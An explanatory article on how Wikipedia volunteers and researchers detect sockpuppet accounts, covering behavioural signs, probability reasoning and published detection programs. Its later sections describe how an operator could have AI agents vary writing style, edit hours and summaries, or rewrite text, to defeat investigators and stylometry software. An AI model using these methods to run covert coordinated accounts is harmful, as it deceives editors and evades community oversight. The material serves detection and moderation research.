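Overlap in obscure articles is useful evidence that two accounts are connected. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so two people with short edit histories seldom edit the same little-read one by chance. The overlap is even more suspicious if the shared articles are unrelated. One profile in Wikipedia's long-term abuse list, where volunteers describe repeat offenders, includes articles on a king from the Book of Daniel, a painter and a lawyer. The operator had followed other editors to these articles and then edited them with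 several sockpuppets. Overlap means less between very active accounts, as Blablubbs points out, because someone who has edited fifty thousand pages has edited the same pages as a great many other people.

Wikimedia researchers (2020) checked which accounts had edited the same pages in 996 known sockpuppet groups that were active in 2020 and had 3,766 accounts between them. In 59% of the groups, shared pages connected all the accounts, either directly or through other accounts in the group. In 40%, at least one account had no page in common with any of the others. The remaining 1% fell into separate clusters. The researchers counted articles, their talk pages and drafts, but not deletion discussions, so they would have missed accounts that overlapped only when voting there. Overlap is probably less common in groups that nobody has caught, since it is one of the things that gets a group caught.

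Restored text is another strong sign when the editor who restores it has no history with the article. The identical wording proves little, because anyone can bring back an old version from the page history with a click or two. An editor who has watched an article for years may restore a paragraph simply because its removal looked like a mistake. Okapi Jones had no such history with the article on the software firm, and few strangers care enough about a small firm's awards to restore a passage about them.

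Repeated errors and odd edit summaries are useful because people produce them without thinking. If two accounts keep writing "refs tidyed up", a shared interest in the article's subject doesn't explain the shared misspelling. Summaries that the software fills in are worthless as evidence. Habits other than mistakes can also link accounts. In a 2015 case from Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations, the reporter cited a blocked editor's inability to tolerate other people's confusion of "its" and "it's" in talk page comments. Many people dislike that error, but fewer raise it with strangers, which makes the habit useful as evidence.

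The hours at which an account edits are weaker evidence. People sleep, and most work or study, so their edits follow a daily pattern. Two accounts with the same pattern may belong to one person, or to two office workers in the same country.

Investigators also look for accounts that never edit at the same time. If Harbourlight and Tarn62 are both busy on most evenings for a year, and one always stops before the other starts, they look like one person switching accounts. This evidence requires a lot of editing from both accounts, because two accounts that are each active for ten minutes a week would rarely overlap anyway. Simultaneous edits don't prove that the accounts belong to different people, since one person can prepare two comments and save them together.

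Expertise in a new account's first edits suggests that the account isn't the person's first. Most beginners don't format a citation perfectly in their first edit, or quote three policies by their abbreviations. But such skill doesn't show which earlier account the person had, or whether they did anything wrong with it. They may have edited for years without logging in, or on Wikipedia in another language, or may be making a permitted clean start.

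Accounts that vote the same way are suspicious mainly when other people disagree with them. If ten editors all want to delete a hopeless article, no two of them stand out. A pattern is harder to attribute to chance when the same two accounts turn up in six unrelated discussions and take the losing side every time. Even then, something outside the site may have drawn them there. Blablubbs gives the example of people from all over the world who arrive to argue for a K-pop band because they read the same Twitter post.

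Moderators elsewhere rely on much the same signs. *Sock Puppet*, a guide from IFTAS, which supports the moderators of independent social networks, lists shared phrasing, shared grammatical errors, activity at the same times, and accounts that respond almost exclusively to each other.

### Tools for comparing histories

Volunteers have built free tools for much of this work. Wikipedia's guide to user interaction investigations, in its 2024 version, describes four of them:

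- Interaction Timeline takes two accounts and puts their edits to shared pages in order of time, one account on each side. Whenever activity passes from one to the other, it gives the time in between.
- Editor Interaction Analyzer takes two or three accounts and sorts their shared pages by the shortest time between their edits.
- Intersect Contribs takes two to eight accounts and finds the pages they have all edited.
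- Intertwined contributions merges the edits of two accounts into a single list.

Interaction Timeline would show the nine minutes between Tarn62's comment about the trade magazine and Okapi Jones's change of mind. Intertwined contributions is better for checking whether two accounts ever edit at the same time, because it includes pages that only one of them has edited.

Intersect Contribs can mislead an investigator who enters a whole group of accounts at once, because it lists only pages that every account has edited, according to its page on Toolforge, Wikimedia's hosting service for such tools. If accounts A and B both edited one page, and B and C both edited another, the tool may find nothing for the three together. To find these overlaps, the investigator has to compare the accounts in pairs, which is easy for three accounts but takes 780 comparisons for forty.

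All four tools also require the investigator to already have some names. Stanford's researchers, who wrote software to find suspicious pages, concluded that such tools were good for finding leads, but that piecing together a coordinated attack required human intuition.

### The duck test

If an account behaves just like a known sockpuppet, volunteers may treat it as one. Wikipedians call this the duck test, and blocks based on it are called duck blocks. An administrator could use it to block Quayside for citing the same pages of the same magazine in the same odd style as the known sockpuppet, even if all the connection data had expired. The test is reasonable as long as the accounts resemble each other in ways that few other people do, so a shared dislike of a politician isn't enough.

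Volunteers can sometimes sanction an account without establishing who runs it. Under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, a new user who joins in someone else's behaviour, and seems to be editing only for that purpose, may face the same sanctions as the person they joined. Closely connected people who edit with the same objectives may also be treated as one user. If Quayside turned out to belong to the marketing manager's sister, an administrator could still block it.

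However, behavioural similarity is easier to dispute than a server record. A post on the Oxford Internet Institute's blog criticises a block by an administrator who had access to CheckUser but acknowledged relying mainly on behaviour. The writer pointed out that connection data usually went back only a couple of months, and could not see how there could be technical evidence for the link. The block led to a request for arbitration.

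### Putting numbers on a resemblance

The duck test has no fixed threshold, and administrators mostly judge by experience how much resemblance is enough. Probability theory offers a way to check that judgment:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each sign

The prior odds are the odds that two accounts share an operator before anyone looks at the signs. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when accounts share an operator than when they don't. A sign with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For example, Blablubbs reckons that accused editors deny the charge in 95% of cases, whether or not it is true, so a denial barely changes the odds.

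Suppose that, some months after Quayside's block, the reporter wonders whether an account called Millrace is also run by the marketing manager. Millrace has not edited the article on the firm, but it cites "pgs. 3 til 5" of a book, has edited some of the same obscure articles as Harbourlight, and is active at the same hours. All the figures below are invented.

| Sign | Accounts with the same operator | Unrelated accounts | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
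|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 2,000 |
| Rare phrase | 60% | 1% | 60 | 3 to 100 |
| Article overlap | 50% | 2% | 25 | 3 to 4 |
| Matching hours | 80% | 20% | 4 | 3 to 1 |

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%, which may be easier to see by counting accounts. If the marketing manager has hidden 100 accounts among 200,000 unrelated ones, the rare phrase appears in 60 of his accounts and 2,000 of the others. Requiring article overlap as well leaves 30 of his and 40 of the others, and also requiring matching hours leaves 24 and 8. So 24 of the 32 accounts that show all three signs are his, or 75%.

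This is a strong suspicion, but if administrators blocked all 32 accounts, a quarter of the blocks would be mistakes, and they would miss the other 76 accounts he controls. One more independent sign with a ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 30 to 1, or about 97%. If Millrace added the paragraph about the firm's awards, that might well be enough.

Volunteers don't normally do this arithmetic, and the true ratios would be hard to measure. But some have long known about the statistical traps. In *Privacy, openness, trust and transparency on Wikipedia*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Germany, HaeB (2009) planned to cover known fallacies in sockpuppet investigations and to relate some of Wikipedians' home-grown methods to results from forensic linguistics.

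### How the evidence can look stronger than it is

A common error is to count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each sign adds evidence that the others don't already account for. Suppose the obscure articles that Millrace and Harbourlight share are all about villages on one stretch of coast. Most people who edit those articles probably live in that region, so they are awake at the same times. Once the reporter has counted the article overlap, the matching hours add no further evidence, and their ratio should be 1. The odds fall back to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so a case that had looked fairly good is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

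Language habits can also share a single cause. If two editors both grew up speaking Polish, they may both leave out "the" and misuse the same preposition, and a reporter may list these habits as two separate signs.

Searching enough accounts can also turn up a match by chance. In the invented example, eight unrelated accounts show all three signs by coincidence. If the reporter searched all 200,000 accounts for one that resembled Harbourlight, she might find one of these eight, even if the marketing manager had stopped editing. Any of them would look quite incriminating to someone who didn't know how many accounts she had searched.

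A search through many possible signs has the same effect. If she compares 200 habits, and unrelated pairs share each of them 1% of the time, she should expect two matches between complete strangers. A report that lists only those two will make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Reports also tend to leave out differences, although these count too. If Millrace and Harbourlight edited at quite different hours, that would be four times as common among unrelated accounts (80%) as among the manager's own (20%). Even with the phrase and the article overlap, the probability would then be only about 16%.

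The third error is to ignore the base rate. The three ratios multiply to 6,000, but this would put the odds that Millrace is a sockpuppet at 6,000 to 1 only if the odds had been even to begin with. Researchers often test detection software on samples with even odds, where half the accounts are sockpuppets. Wikimedia's researchers warn that a program can do well on such a sample and still produce far more false alarms than correct ones on the real site.

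The starting odds depend on how the account came to the reporter's attention. If a search of the whole site turned up Millrace, 1 to 2,000 may be too high. If Millrace had arrived in the deletion discussion an hour after the administrator blocked Harbourlight, she might reasonably start from 1 to 20, and the same three signs would raise the odds to 300 to 1. She would then have to leave the deletion discussion out of the article overlap to avoid counting it twice.

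### The same case with AI agents

Now suppose the marketing manager has AI agents write the edits and gives each persona its own way of citing pages. His accounts then share the rare phrase no more often than strangers do, so its ratio falls to 1. Article overlap and matching hours raise the odds from 1:2,000 to only 1:20, or a probability of about 5%. If he also gives the personas different working hours, only the article overlap remains as evidence, and the probability falls to about 1%.

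Agents can also make unrelated editors look alike. Suppose a popular language model often writes page numbers in the style "pgs. 14 til 17", and 20% of unrelated editors now do the same because they use that model. The phrase still appears in 60% of the manager's accounts, but its ratio falls from 60 to 3. The odds are then 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%.

An investigator who didn't know about the model would still think the phrase was rare and arrive at 75%. If she reported accounts on that basis, about seven in eight would belong to innocent people. Some of those people might be following the rules on AI, since editors may let a model suggest improvements to their own writing. Proving that a machine wrote the text of both accounts wouldn't help much, because that would be true of many unrelated pairs.

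These variations depend on the manager's instructions working perfectly, and they may not. Agents might drift back to the same phrases after a few weeks, and trained classifiers might detect similarities that a human reader would miss. But a volunteer can no longer assume that an odd phrase belongs to one person, and the original case rested mostly on that assumption.

### Habits and purposes

Some signs come from the operator's habits and others from the purpose of the accounts. The marketing manager can stop misspelling "tidied" without losing anything, but he benefits from having three votes to keep his article. Using an agent makes his habits easy to change, but removing the purpose would make the accounts useless to him.

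Repeated errors and distinctive edit summaries lose the most value as evidence when AI agents run the accounts. A person has to watch every line they type for months to avoid leaving these signs, while an operator can give each agent a different style with a few sentences of instructions. Some similarities may remain by accident, but investigators would first have to find out whether they come from the operator or from a model that thousands of other people use.

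Timing signs are not much more reliable. An operator can schedule one persona to edit in the early morning and another in the evening. The operator can also have two agents write long replies in different discussions at the same time, which a volunteer might take as evidence of two people.

AI makes early expertise less informative about new accounts. An honest newcomer who asks a chatbot how to format a citation may look like an experienced editor. A dishonest operator can tell an agent to pass as a newcomer by making a few beginner's mistakes, asking for help and thanking the person who answers.

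Accounts run by one person edit the same articles partly out of habit and partly because they serve the same purpose. The marketing manager's interest in the villages near his home is a habit, and he can hide it by giving each persona different hobbies. His personas can't all avoid the article on the firm, but they can make thousands of other edits, so that their overlap on one obscure page looks like a coincidence between busy editors. Blablubbs's caution about very active accounts is sensible for people, but an operator with agents could exploit it. Volunteers can respond by checking what the accounts did on the pages they shared. If two accounts both defended the firm's awards, that is stronger evidence of a connection than if they both fixed commas.

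Searches for restored text need a similar adjustment. Each agent can repeat the claim about the awards in a newly written paragraph instead of putting back the old one word for word, so a search for identical wording would find nothing. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) describes a trial of a method that might help. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, used a language model to group editors by the meaning of their edits to the article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and 48 linked pages about Ukraine. The data covered 1,988 editors and more than 13,000 revisions. This method could group accounts that make the same claim in different words, but it could also group people who simply agree.

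Votes are probably the hardest behaviour to disguise, at least for an operator with one goal. Harbourlight, Tarn62 and Okapi Jones all have to vote on the same side of the same deletion discussion before it closes. A firm that sells such services to many clients can vary which accounts vote together. With 39 accounts, it could send three to each of 247 discussions without any two accounts meeting more than once, and each account would vote in only 19. An investigator who compared any two accounts could not infer coordination from a single shared discussion.

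She would do better to start from the articles. If she suspected that several companies had hired the same firm, she could list everyone who had defended their articles and check whether the same few accounts kept appearing. Stanford's researchers also usually began with suspicious pages and then looked at who had edited them. One page, about a Sri Lankan member of parliament, received 32 edits in a month but only 499 views. Two accounts had repeatedly tried to add around 17,000 characters about his positions, awards and publications, which made their purpose fairly clear without comparing their spelling.

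Accounts that share a purpose don't necessarily share an operator. Wikipedia's essay on single-purpose accounts applies the term to accounts that edit one narrow subject and to accounts whose edits to many articles seem to serve a common purpose. An enthusiast can fit that description as easily as a paid agent. In 2022, The Signpost discussed a report on editors who had inserted pro-Russian bias into articles. The researchers suspected that some operators had split their edits between accounts to avoid detection, but considered the network only suggestive of coordination. It remained unclear whether the Kremlin had commissioned any of the edits.

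This is why Blablubbs wants evidence of coordination and not just of a shared opinion. In the software firm's case, the evidence is that three accounts took turns restoring the same paragraph, and that one account vouched for a magazine another had cited. Even if agents did this in different styles and at different hours, a volunteer could still link to every step. The marketing manager can delay leaving such evidence by having his personas only fix punctuation, but they don't help his article until they start to defend it.

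## Software that links accounts by writing style and metadata

A volunteer who compares Quayside with Harbourlight might read a few dozen edits and notice the odd page references. A program can compare thousands of edits and weigh hundreds of habits, including ones few readers would notice, such as how often an editor writes "since". Researchers have built programs like this for Wikipedia since at least 2013. Some use stylometry, which attributes text to an author by measuring features of the writing. Others use metadata, such as the time and size of each edit. The published scores often look good, but they depend heavily on what the program had to decide and which accounts the researchers gave it.

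### Three different questions

A program that tries to decide whether a single account, say Tarn62, is a sockpuppet has no other account to compare it with, so it has to look for traits that sockpuppets have in common. But Tarn62 is a sockpuppet only because the same person also runs Harbourlight, and Tarn62's own edits may not show that.

The question of whether Tarn62 and Harbourlight share an operator is closer to what investigators have to settle, but someone must already have picked out those two accounts to compare.

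The program can also start from Harbourlight and rank other accounts by how closely they resemble it. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, did this for people who come back under a new name after a ban. They scored each ranking as 1 divided by the position of the correct account, so second place scored 0.5. The average score was 0.97, which means the banned account was nearly always ranked first.

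The same researchers got weaker results when their program judged a single account. They measured its performance on these tasks by AUROC, the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50%. Their program reached 85% at detecting ban evaders early and 78% at predicting who would evade a ban.

### The first classifiers

*A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013) covers only talk pages, because articles have a uniform style that hides the writer. The researchers measured 239 features of each comment, including punctuation, parts of speech and the frequency of 150 common words. They also added habits they noticed while reading comments, such as writing "i" for "I". The operator -Inanna- and the sockpuppet Altau both left out the space after full stops.

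For each case, the program trained on comments by the suspected operator's main account and by other people on the same talk pages. It then classified each comment by the accused account separately and used the majority result. The accused accounts had only about eight comments each.

The program was right in 69% of 77 cases. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are, was 72%. That is only three points higher than the F1 score from calling every account a sockpuppet, which would have been 69% because slightly more than half of them were.

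More data hardly improved the results. Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, collected 623 cases and had the program compare pairs of editors. It achieved an F1 score of 73%.

Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, studied news and entertainment sites instead of Wikipedia. Their data covered 62.7 million posts by 2.9 million users in nine communities that used the commenting service Disqus. Because nobody had investigated these accounts, they counted two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. They excluded the most heavily shared addresses. This rule identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups.

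The program's AUROC was only 68% for distinguishing a single sockpuppet from an ordinary user, but 91% for distinguishing a pair of sockpuppets from a pair containing an ordinary user. The second result is partly circular, because the researchers had selected accounts that posted together, and the program could use the number of discussions two accounts shared to identify sockpuppet pairs. Still, it makes sense that finding a second account is easier once the first is known.

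Kumar and colleagues also found that operators mostly didn't give their accounts distinct personalities. Two accounts in a group wrote more like each other than like a comparable ordinary user. The accounts' email addresses, which only administrators could see, resembled each other more than their display names did, so operators seem to have taken more care over what other users could see.

*Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia* (Sakib and Spezzano, 2022) describes the best-known yes-or-no classifier for Wikipedia sockpuppets. It used 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets and combined features of each account's activity with the meaning of its text. Its F1 score was 82%, or 73% when it was given only an account's first edit. A single edit seldom contains much evidence of who made it, so the classifier may have been recognising edits that looked abusive.

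Some reported results are implausibly good. In *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, an undergraduate project at Edinburgh, Mielinytė (2023) criticises a 2016 study by Yamak and colleagues that reported 98% precision with 2% false alarms. In that study, the share of sockpuppets caught and the share of innocent accounts flagged always added up to exactly 100%. There is no reason they should, but the shares of sockpuppets caught and missed always do, so Yamak and colleagues may have reported the share of sockpuppets missed as the share of innocent accounts flagged.

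Mielinytė rebuilt several types of earlier models and tested them on the same 4,966 accounts, half of them sockpuppets. RoBERTa, a newer language model, did best. It caught 84.4% of the sockpuppets and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the innocent accounts, which she considered too many for a program to act on its own.

### Learning one operator's habits

A program trained on many sockpuppets learns what they have in common, but an investigator wants to know what is distinctive about Harbourlight. Harbourlight may have made only a few dozen edits, and modern language software usually needs far more text. Raszewski and De Kock tried to address this problem with meta-learning, in which a program trains on many small problems so that it can learn the next one quickly.

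The researchers turned each of their 23,610 groups of confirmed sockpuppets into a separate problem. For comparison, they collected other people's edits to the same articles in the same period, aiming for two for every sockpuppet edit. Removing groups with too little data left 13,549 problems, of which they used 12,194 for training and 1,355 for the final test.

In every test case, the program learns from the account with the most edits in the group and is then tested on recognising edits by the group's other accounts. This is realistic because an investigator may have plenty of material from Harbourlight but doesn't know in advance how the marketing manager changes his style when he logs in as Tarn62. For each edit, the program sees only the article's title and the edit summary.

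RoBERTa first converts these words into numbers. A second network, the encoder, then learns to place one operator's edits close together and other people's edits further away. It trains on three edits at a time, two by the operator and one by somebody else. Finally, a small classifier labels each edit as the operator's or somebody else's.

Meta-learning gives the encoder a good starting point. Raszewski and De Kock used a method called Reptile, which works like this:

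1. Start with a set of encoder settings, θ.
2. Pick one practice case and make a copy of the settings.
3. Train the copy on that case for a few steps (they used five), which gives new settings, θ′.
4. Move the original settings part of the way towards the new ones: θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ), where they set ε to 0.2.
5. Go back to step 2 with another case.

Suppose one setting starts at 1.0 and training on the first case moves the copy to 2.0. Reptile then moves the original a fifth of the way, to 1.2. The next copy starts at 1.2 and ends at 0.7, so the original moves back to 1.1. After thousands of cases, the settings reach values from which a little training produces a good solution for most operators. For a new case, such as Harbourlight's, the program goes through the main account's edits at most ten times before assessing the other accounts.

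The results, averaged over the test cases, were as follows:

| Preparation before the new case | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random guessing | 50.1% | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| None, encoder learns from the new case only | 68.3% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary training on all practice cases merged | 62.7% | 51.5% | 74.8% |
| Reptile | 79.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Best possible with these data | 96.7% | 95.4% | 81.7% |

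Reptile barely changed recall but raised precision by almost ten points, so its main benefit was fewer false alarms. Its AUROC was still about 79% in cases with only 10 to 19 sockpuppet edits.

More surprisingly, the merged-training row shows that a program trained on thousands of sockpuppets together did worse than one trained on none. This suggests that sockpuppets' edit summaries have little style in common, and that programs do better when they learn each operator's style separately.

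The method fails when the summaries contain too little to learn from. In one group, the accounts usually left the summary blank, and Reptile raised the AUROC only from 52% to 54%. In another, they mostly wrote the name of the section they had edited, as many honest editors do, and the AUROC rose from 58% to 61%. About a quarter of all edits in the data had no summary, and the program couldn't distinguish an operator who never wrote summaries from anyone else who didn't. The marketing manager could therefore defeat this version by leaving the summaries blank, without using AI.

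Raszewski and De Kock suggest giving the program the text that each edit adds or removes. They think the program could provide extra evidence or alert volunteers to suspicious accounts, but isn't good enough to replace an investigation.

### Why the older scores look better

Reptile's F1 score was 67.5%, lower than Sakib and Spezzano's 82% and Solorio and colleagues' 72%. The tests differed in at least three ways, so the lower score doesn't mean that the newer program is worse.

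The F1 score depends on how many of the test examples are sockpuppets. In the first study by Solorio and colleagues, a program that flagged every example as a sockpuppet would have scored 69%. In the newer test, about 34% of the edits came from sockpuppets, so the same program would have scored only about 51%. Compared with flagging every example, the older program scored 3 points higher and Reptile scored about 16 points higher.

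Reptile evaluates one edit at a time from a few words, whereas the 2013 program could combine several talk page comments to evaluate an account. Those comments averaged 529 characters in the larger collection.

Raszewski and De Kock object that earlier researchers trained on several accounts from each group, which shows the program how the operator varies their style. This objection is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to the first study by Solorio and colleagues, which also trained on the main account and tested on the others.

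### What the scores would mean on the real site

Reptile's precision of 69% applies only to data in which a third of the edits come from sockpuppets. Estimating its precision on other data requires its false-positive rate, the share of innocent edits it flags. Raszewski and De Kock don't report this rate, but their other figures imply it.

Of every 1,000 edits in their data, about 344 come from sockpuppets, and a program with 70.8% recall flags 244 of those. If these correct flags make up 69.4% of everything the program flags, it flags about 351 edits in total, including 107 innocent ones. It therefore wrongly flags about 16% of the 656 innocent edits.

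Now suppose that only 1% of edits come from sockpuppets. Among 10,000 edits, the program finds 71 of the 100 sockpuppet edits, but it also flags about 1,600 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Its precision is then about 4%. The general formula, with *s* for the share of edits that come from sockpuppets, is:

precision = (*s* × recall) / (*s* × recall + (1 − *s*) × false-positive rate)

To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the program could flag only about one innocent edit in 1,250. It currently flags about one in six. A flag has a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, about the same as the matching hours in the invented case of Millrace.

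The 4% is approximate because Raszewski and De Kock averaged precision and recall over cases of different sizes, and such averages can't be combined exactly. The innocent edits also came from articles that the sockpuppets had edited. The program might raise fewer false alarms on unrelated articles, because it also takes the title as input.

Combining several edits from each account should also help. If the program judged nine edits per account, accused only accounts with at least five flagged edits, and made independent mistakes, it would catch 91% of sockpuppets and accuse fewer than 1% of innocent accounts. If 1% of accounts were sockpuppets, precision would rise from 4% to slightly over half. The real improvement would be smaller because the mistakes are not independent. For example, an honest editor who never writes summaries may look like the operator in all nine edits.

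Flags look much more reliable in an open investigation, because somebody already had a reason to suspect the accounts. The larger collection by Solorio and colleagues contains 410 real investigations, of which volunteers had confirmed 305, or 74%. If Reptile's error rates held there, more than 90% of its flags would be right, but about half of what it cleared would still come from sockpuppets. Its error rates might also be worse there, because a wrongly accused person probably resembles the operator more than an editor nobody suspected does.

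### A newer program with much higher scores

A more recent paper, *FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, 2026), seems to overcome the problem that sockpuppets are rare. It used the data that Raszewski and De Kock had published, but classified whole accounts. Of the 3.3 million accounts, 4% were sockpuppets. The program found 74.5% of these, and 91.1% of the accounts it flagged were sockpuppets. Those figures imply that it flagged only about 0.3% of innocent accounts, so its precision would still be around 71% if 1% of accounts were sockpuppets.

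The method uses each account's history as training material. The program cuts the history into two to ten consecutive pieces, depending on the number of edits. It describes each piece by the hours of editing, the sizes of edits, the gaps between them, how often the account returns to the same page, and the words in its edit summaries. A neural network then learns to give similar descriptions to pieces from the same account. This step needs no manual labelling, because the program has a record of which account each piece came from. Finally, a simple classifier learns from labelled examples which descriptions tend to belong to sockpuppets.

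The method needs few of these examples. Among accounts with at least ten edits, it was 94.6% accurate with labels for about 1,300 accounts, compared with 95.3% with all the labels. That could make it useful against AI agents, since volunteers will have confirmed few of them at first.

There is good reason to doubt that the program would do as well on the live site, because the data contain the edits of confirmed sockpuppets but only a sample of everyone else's. Someone who has edited Wikipedia ten thousand times may appear with a single edit, or with five edits spread over several years. The program may therefore have learned to distinguish a full history from a thin sample. Yang and colleagues found that its most useful clues were the gaps between edits and the concentration on particular pages, both of which sampling would distort. Removing these clues lowered accuracy by about 10 points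 among the more active accounts, compared with about half a point for removing the words.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues used a version of the data that doesn't show which accounts share an operator. They didn't split any single account between the training and test sets, but two accounts with the same operator, such as Harbourlight and Tarn62, could have ended up in different sets. The program might then have identified a test account by its resemblance to the same operator's account in the training set. Yang and colleagues suggest splitting the data by operator if the operators' identities become available.

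The program also performs poorly on accounts with only one edit, which made up nearly three quarters of the accounts in the data. The AUROC was 68% for these accounts and at least 97% for those with three to nine edits.

### Lists and clusters instead of verdicts

Wikimedia's researchers avoided some of these difficulties by designing a program that only lists accounts similar to a given one, and leaving the decision to checkusers. Such a list can be useful even if most of the accounts on it are innocent, as long as a checkuser can quickly see why each one is there. The researchers were willing to accept somewhat lower accuracy in return for simple explanations, such as a list of pages that both accounts had edited.

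They also wanted to avoid exposing people who have a legitimate private account. Those people must keep their accounts on separate topics, so a program that looks for shared pages should rarely connect them. For the same reason, the program is weak against a careful operator who keeps accounts apart to avoid detection.

Researchers built a prototype called SimilarEditors, which used public records of who had edited which pages, along with other metadata. As of July 2023, Wikimedia had paused its deployment.

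ISD's trial on articles about Ukraine grouped editors without starting from a suspect. The software turned the text before and after each change into numbers that represented its meaning, then averaged these for each editor. It grouped editors with similar averages into 176 clusters, most of which simply brought together people who had edited the same page or topic. Blocked and unblocked editors were thoroughly mixed.

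Six small clusters were more interesting. In one, the four accounts that administrators had blocked for sockpuppetry all belonged to one person, who was fighting over casualty figures. Another consisted of seven IP addresses from one range that had all removed a link to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. ISD found these clusters by looking first at those with many blocked editors, and it had tuned the software to group people blocked for the same reason. The trial therefore shows that the software can group accounts run by one person, but it gives little evidence of how often the method would find a group that nobody had caught.

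AI agents could exploit this averaging. If Harbourlight makes only three edits, all about the firm's awards, the average reflects the awards. If an agent then makes 3,000 unrelated corrections from the same account, the award edits barely affect the average. A program that compared single edits would avoid this problem but would have to make many more comparisons.

### When a language model does the writing

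People tried to evade stylometry long before chatbots existed. In an experiment that Solorio and colleagues describe, volunteers submitted samples of their normal writing. They then wrote 500 words while trying to hide their style, and another passage imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Attribution software did worse on the disguised texts.

Solorio and colleagues thought the volunteers' writing was somewhat artificial because the volunteers had no real reason to hide their identities. Wikipedia's sockpuppet operators do have a reason, but many of them still left out the same spaces and made the same lowercase errors under every account name.

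The marketing manager could write all his comments himself and have a language model rewrite each one in the style of the persona posting it. Misplaced spaces and lowercase "i"s would disappear. The frequencies of common words would probably change too, because the model would produce most of them. He could also have it write varied, sensible edit summaries, which would leave Reptile with little data except the article titles.

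Raszewski and De Kock did not test their program against this kind of rewriting, but they recommend that someone do so. Researchers could test this fairly simply with the same data by training the program on the main account's original summaries, having a language model rewrite the other accounts' summaries, and measuring how far the scores fall.

The test should also include honest editors who use the same model. If rewriting cut Reptile's recall from 71% to 35%, and honest editors' use of the model doubled the false alarm rate to about 33%, the program would flag sockpuppets and innocent people at almost the same rate. A flag would then be very weak evidence that an account is a sockpuppet.

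Imitation may harm innocent editors more than disguise does. If a volunteer could imitate McCarthy, an agent could be made to imitate the editor who proposed deleting the firm's article. A program might then link her to a new account that posts a few crude insults in her style.

### Looking for groups that act together

Some software looks for accounts that repeatedly appear in the same places, regardless of their writing style. Suppose that Harbourlight, Tarn62 and Okapi Jones each take part in 1% of 10,000 deletion discussions. If they chose independently, any two would appear together in about one discussion on average, and all three in 0.01. If all three appeared together in six, chance would be an unlikely explanation. They might share an interest in small software firms, so the program should compare them with other editors who have that interest.

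Kumar and colleagues used a simple rule of this kind to label accounts. It links accounts that repeatedly post within 15 minutes of each other and share an IP address. Requiring repetition makes accidental matches less likely. An operator who gave each persona its own IP address would escape the rule even if all the accounts posted at once.

A study of a platform populated by AI agents tried four signals on 174,458 of them. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classifies an agent as a puppet if it meets any one of these conditions:

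| Signal | Threshold | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Copied text | Over 80% overlap in three-character sequences between posts | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Together, the signals flagged 66% of the agents. The researchers inspected 200 of these by hand and judged 94% of them to be puppets. But nearly all the flags came from bursts and copied text, which a single agent could trigger by posting too fast or repeating itself. Only synchrony required a group to act together, and it flagged 27 agents. Perhaps few groups were that closely synchronised, or perhaps the five-second window was too short. The hand inspection can't show which explanation is right, because it covered only agents that the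 signals had already flagged.

None of the four signals would have detected the marketing manager's accounts. There were only three accounts, they wrote different comments, and Okapi Jones waited nine minutes before agreeing with Tarn62. An AI agent can delay its comments just as easily. A wider time window would catch more such groups, but it would also catch more honest editors who had read the same discussion around the same time.

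Searches for copied text would also miss the swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe, because the agents vary what they write. A program could instead look for accounts that repeatedly defend the same claims or vouch for each other's sources, even days apart, but it would have to analyze the meaning of the discussions.

A language model might be able to do that reading. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests AI agents as investigators, partly on Wikipedia. In one task, three accounts revise the same article about a disaster within a short time, and the agent has to notice a pattern that isn't visible in the article alone. In another, the agent should leave in place an accurate, well-sourced edit about a cartel that an automatic filter has flagged. A failure that the paper calls "collapse under contradiction" was sharpest in the Wikipedia tasks. In these tasks,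 the article reads well and the editor looks established, but the decisive evidence is in page histories and other articles.

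## How editors recognise machine-written text

Even if a chatbot wrote the comments of both Harbourlight and Tarn62, the two accounts may have different operators. Wiki Education, for example, runs programmes that bring new editors to Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation supported 6,357 new editors in autumn 2025, and that its detection software flagged 217 of them for AI text more than once. Any two of the 217 might have shared stock phrases, odd bold type and a recent registration date, but they were separate people who had each used a chatbot.

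Human-written text doesn't clear two accounts either. The marketing manager could type Harbourlight's comments himself and have a model write Tarn62's.

Recognising machine-written text is useful mainly because English Wikipedia now forbids most of it in articles, so volunteers can remove it without finding out who runs the account. Recognising it also helps them decide whose sources to check first.

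### The clean-up project

In 2023 volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair AI-generated content. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, a few of them had noticed a lot of unnatural writing that looked like a chatbot's. The project maintains Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, a long list with examples from articles, drafts and comments. The page has no official force because the wider community hasn't reviewed it.

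The volunteers who maintain the list ask editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem. Removing stray bold type from an article but leaving its invented facts makes the inventions harder to find.

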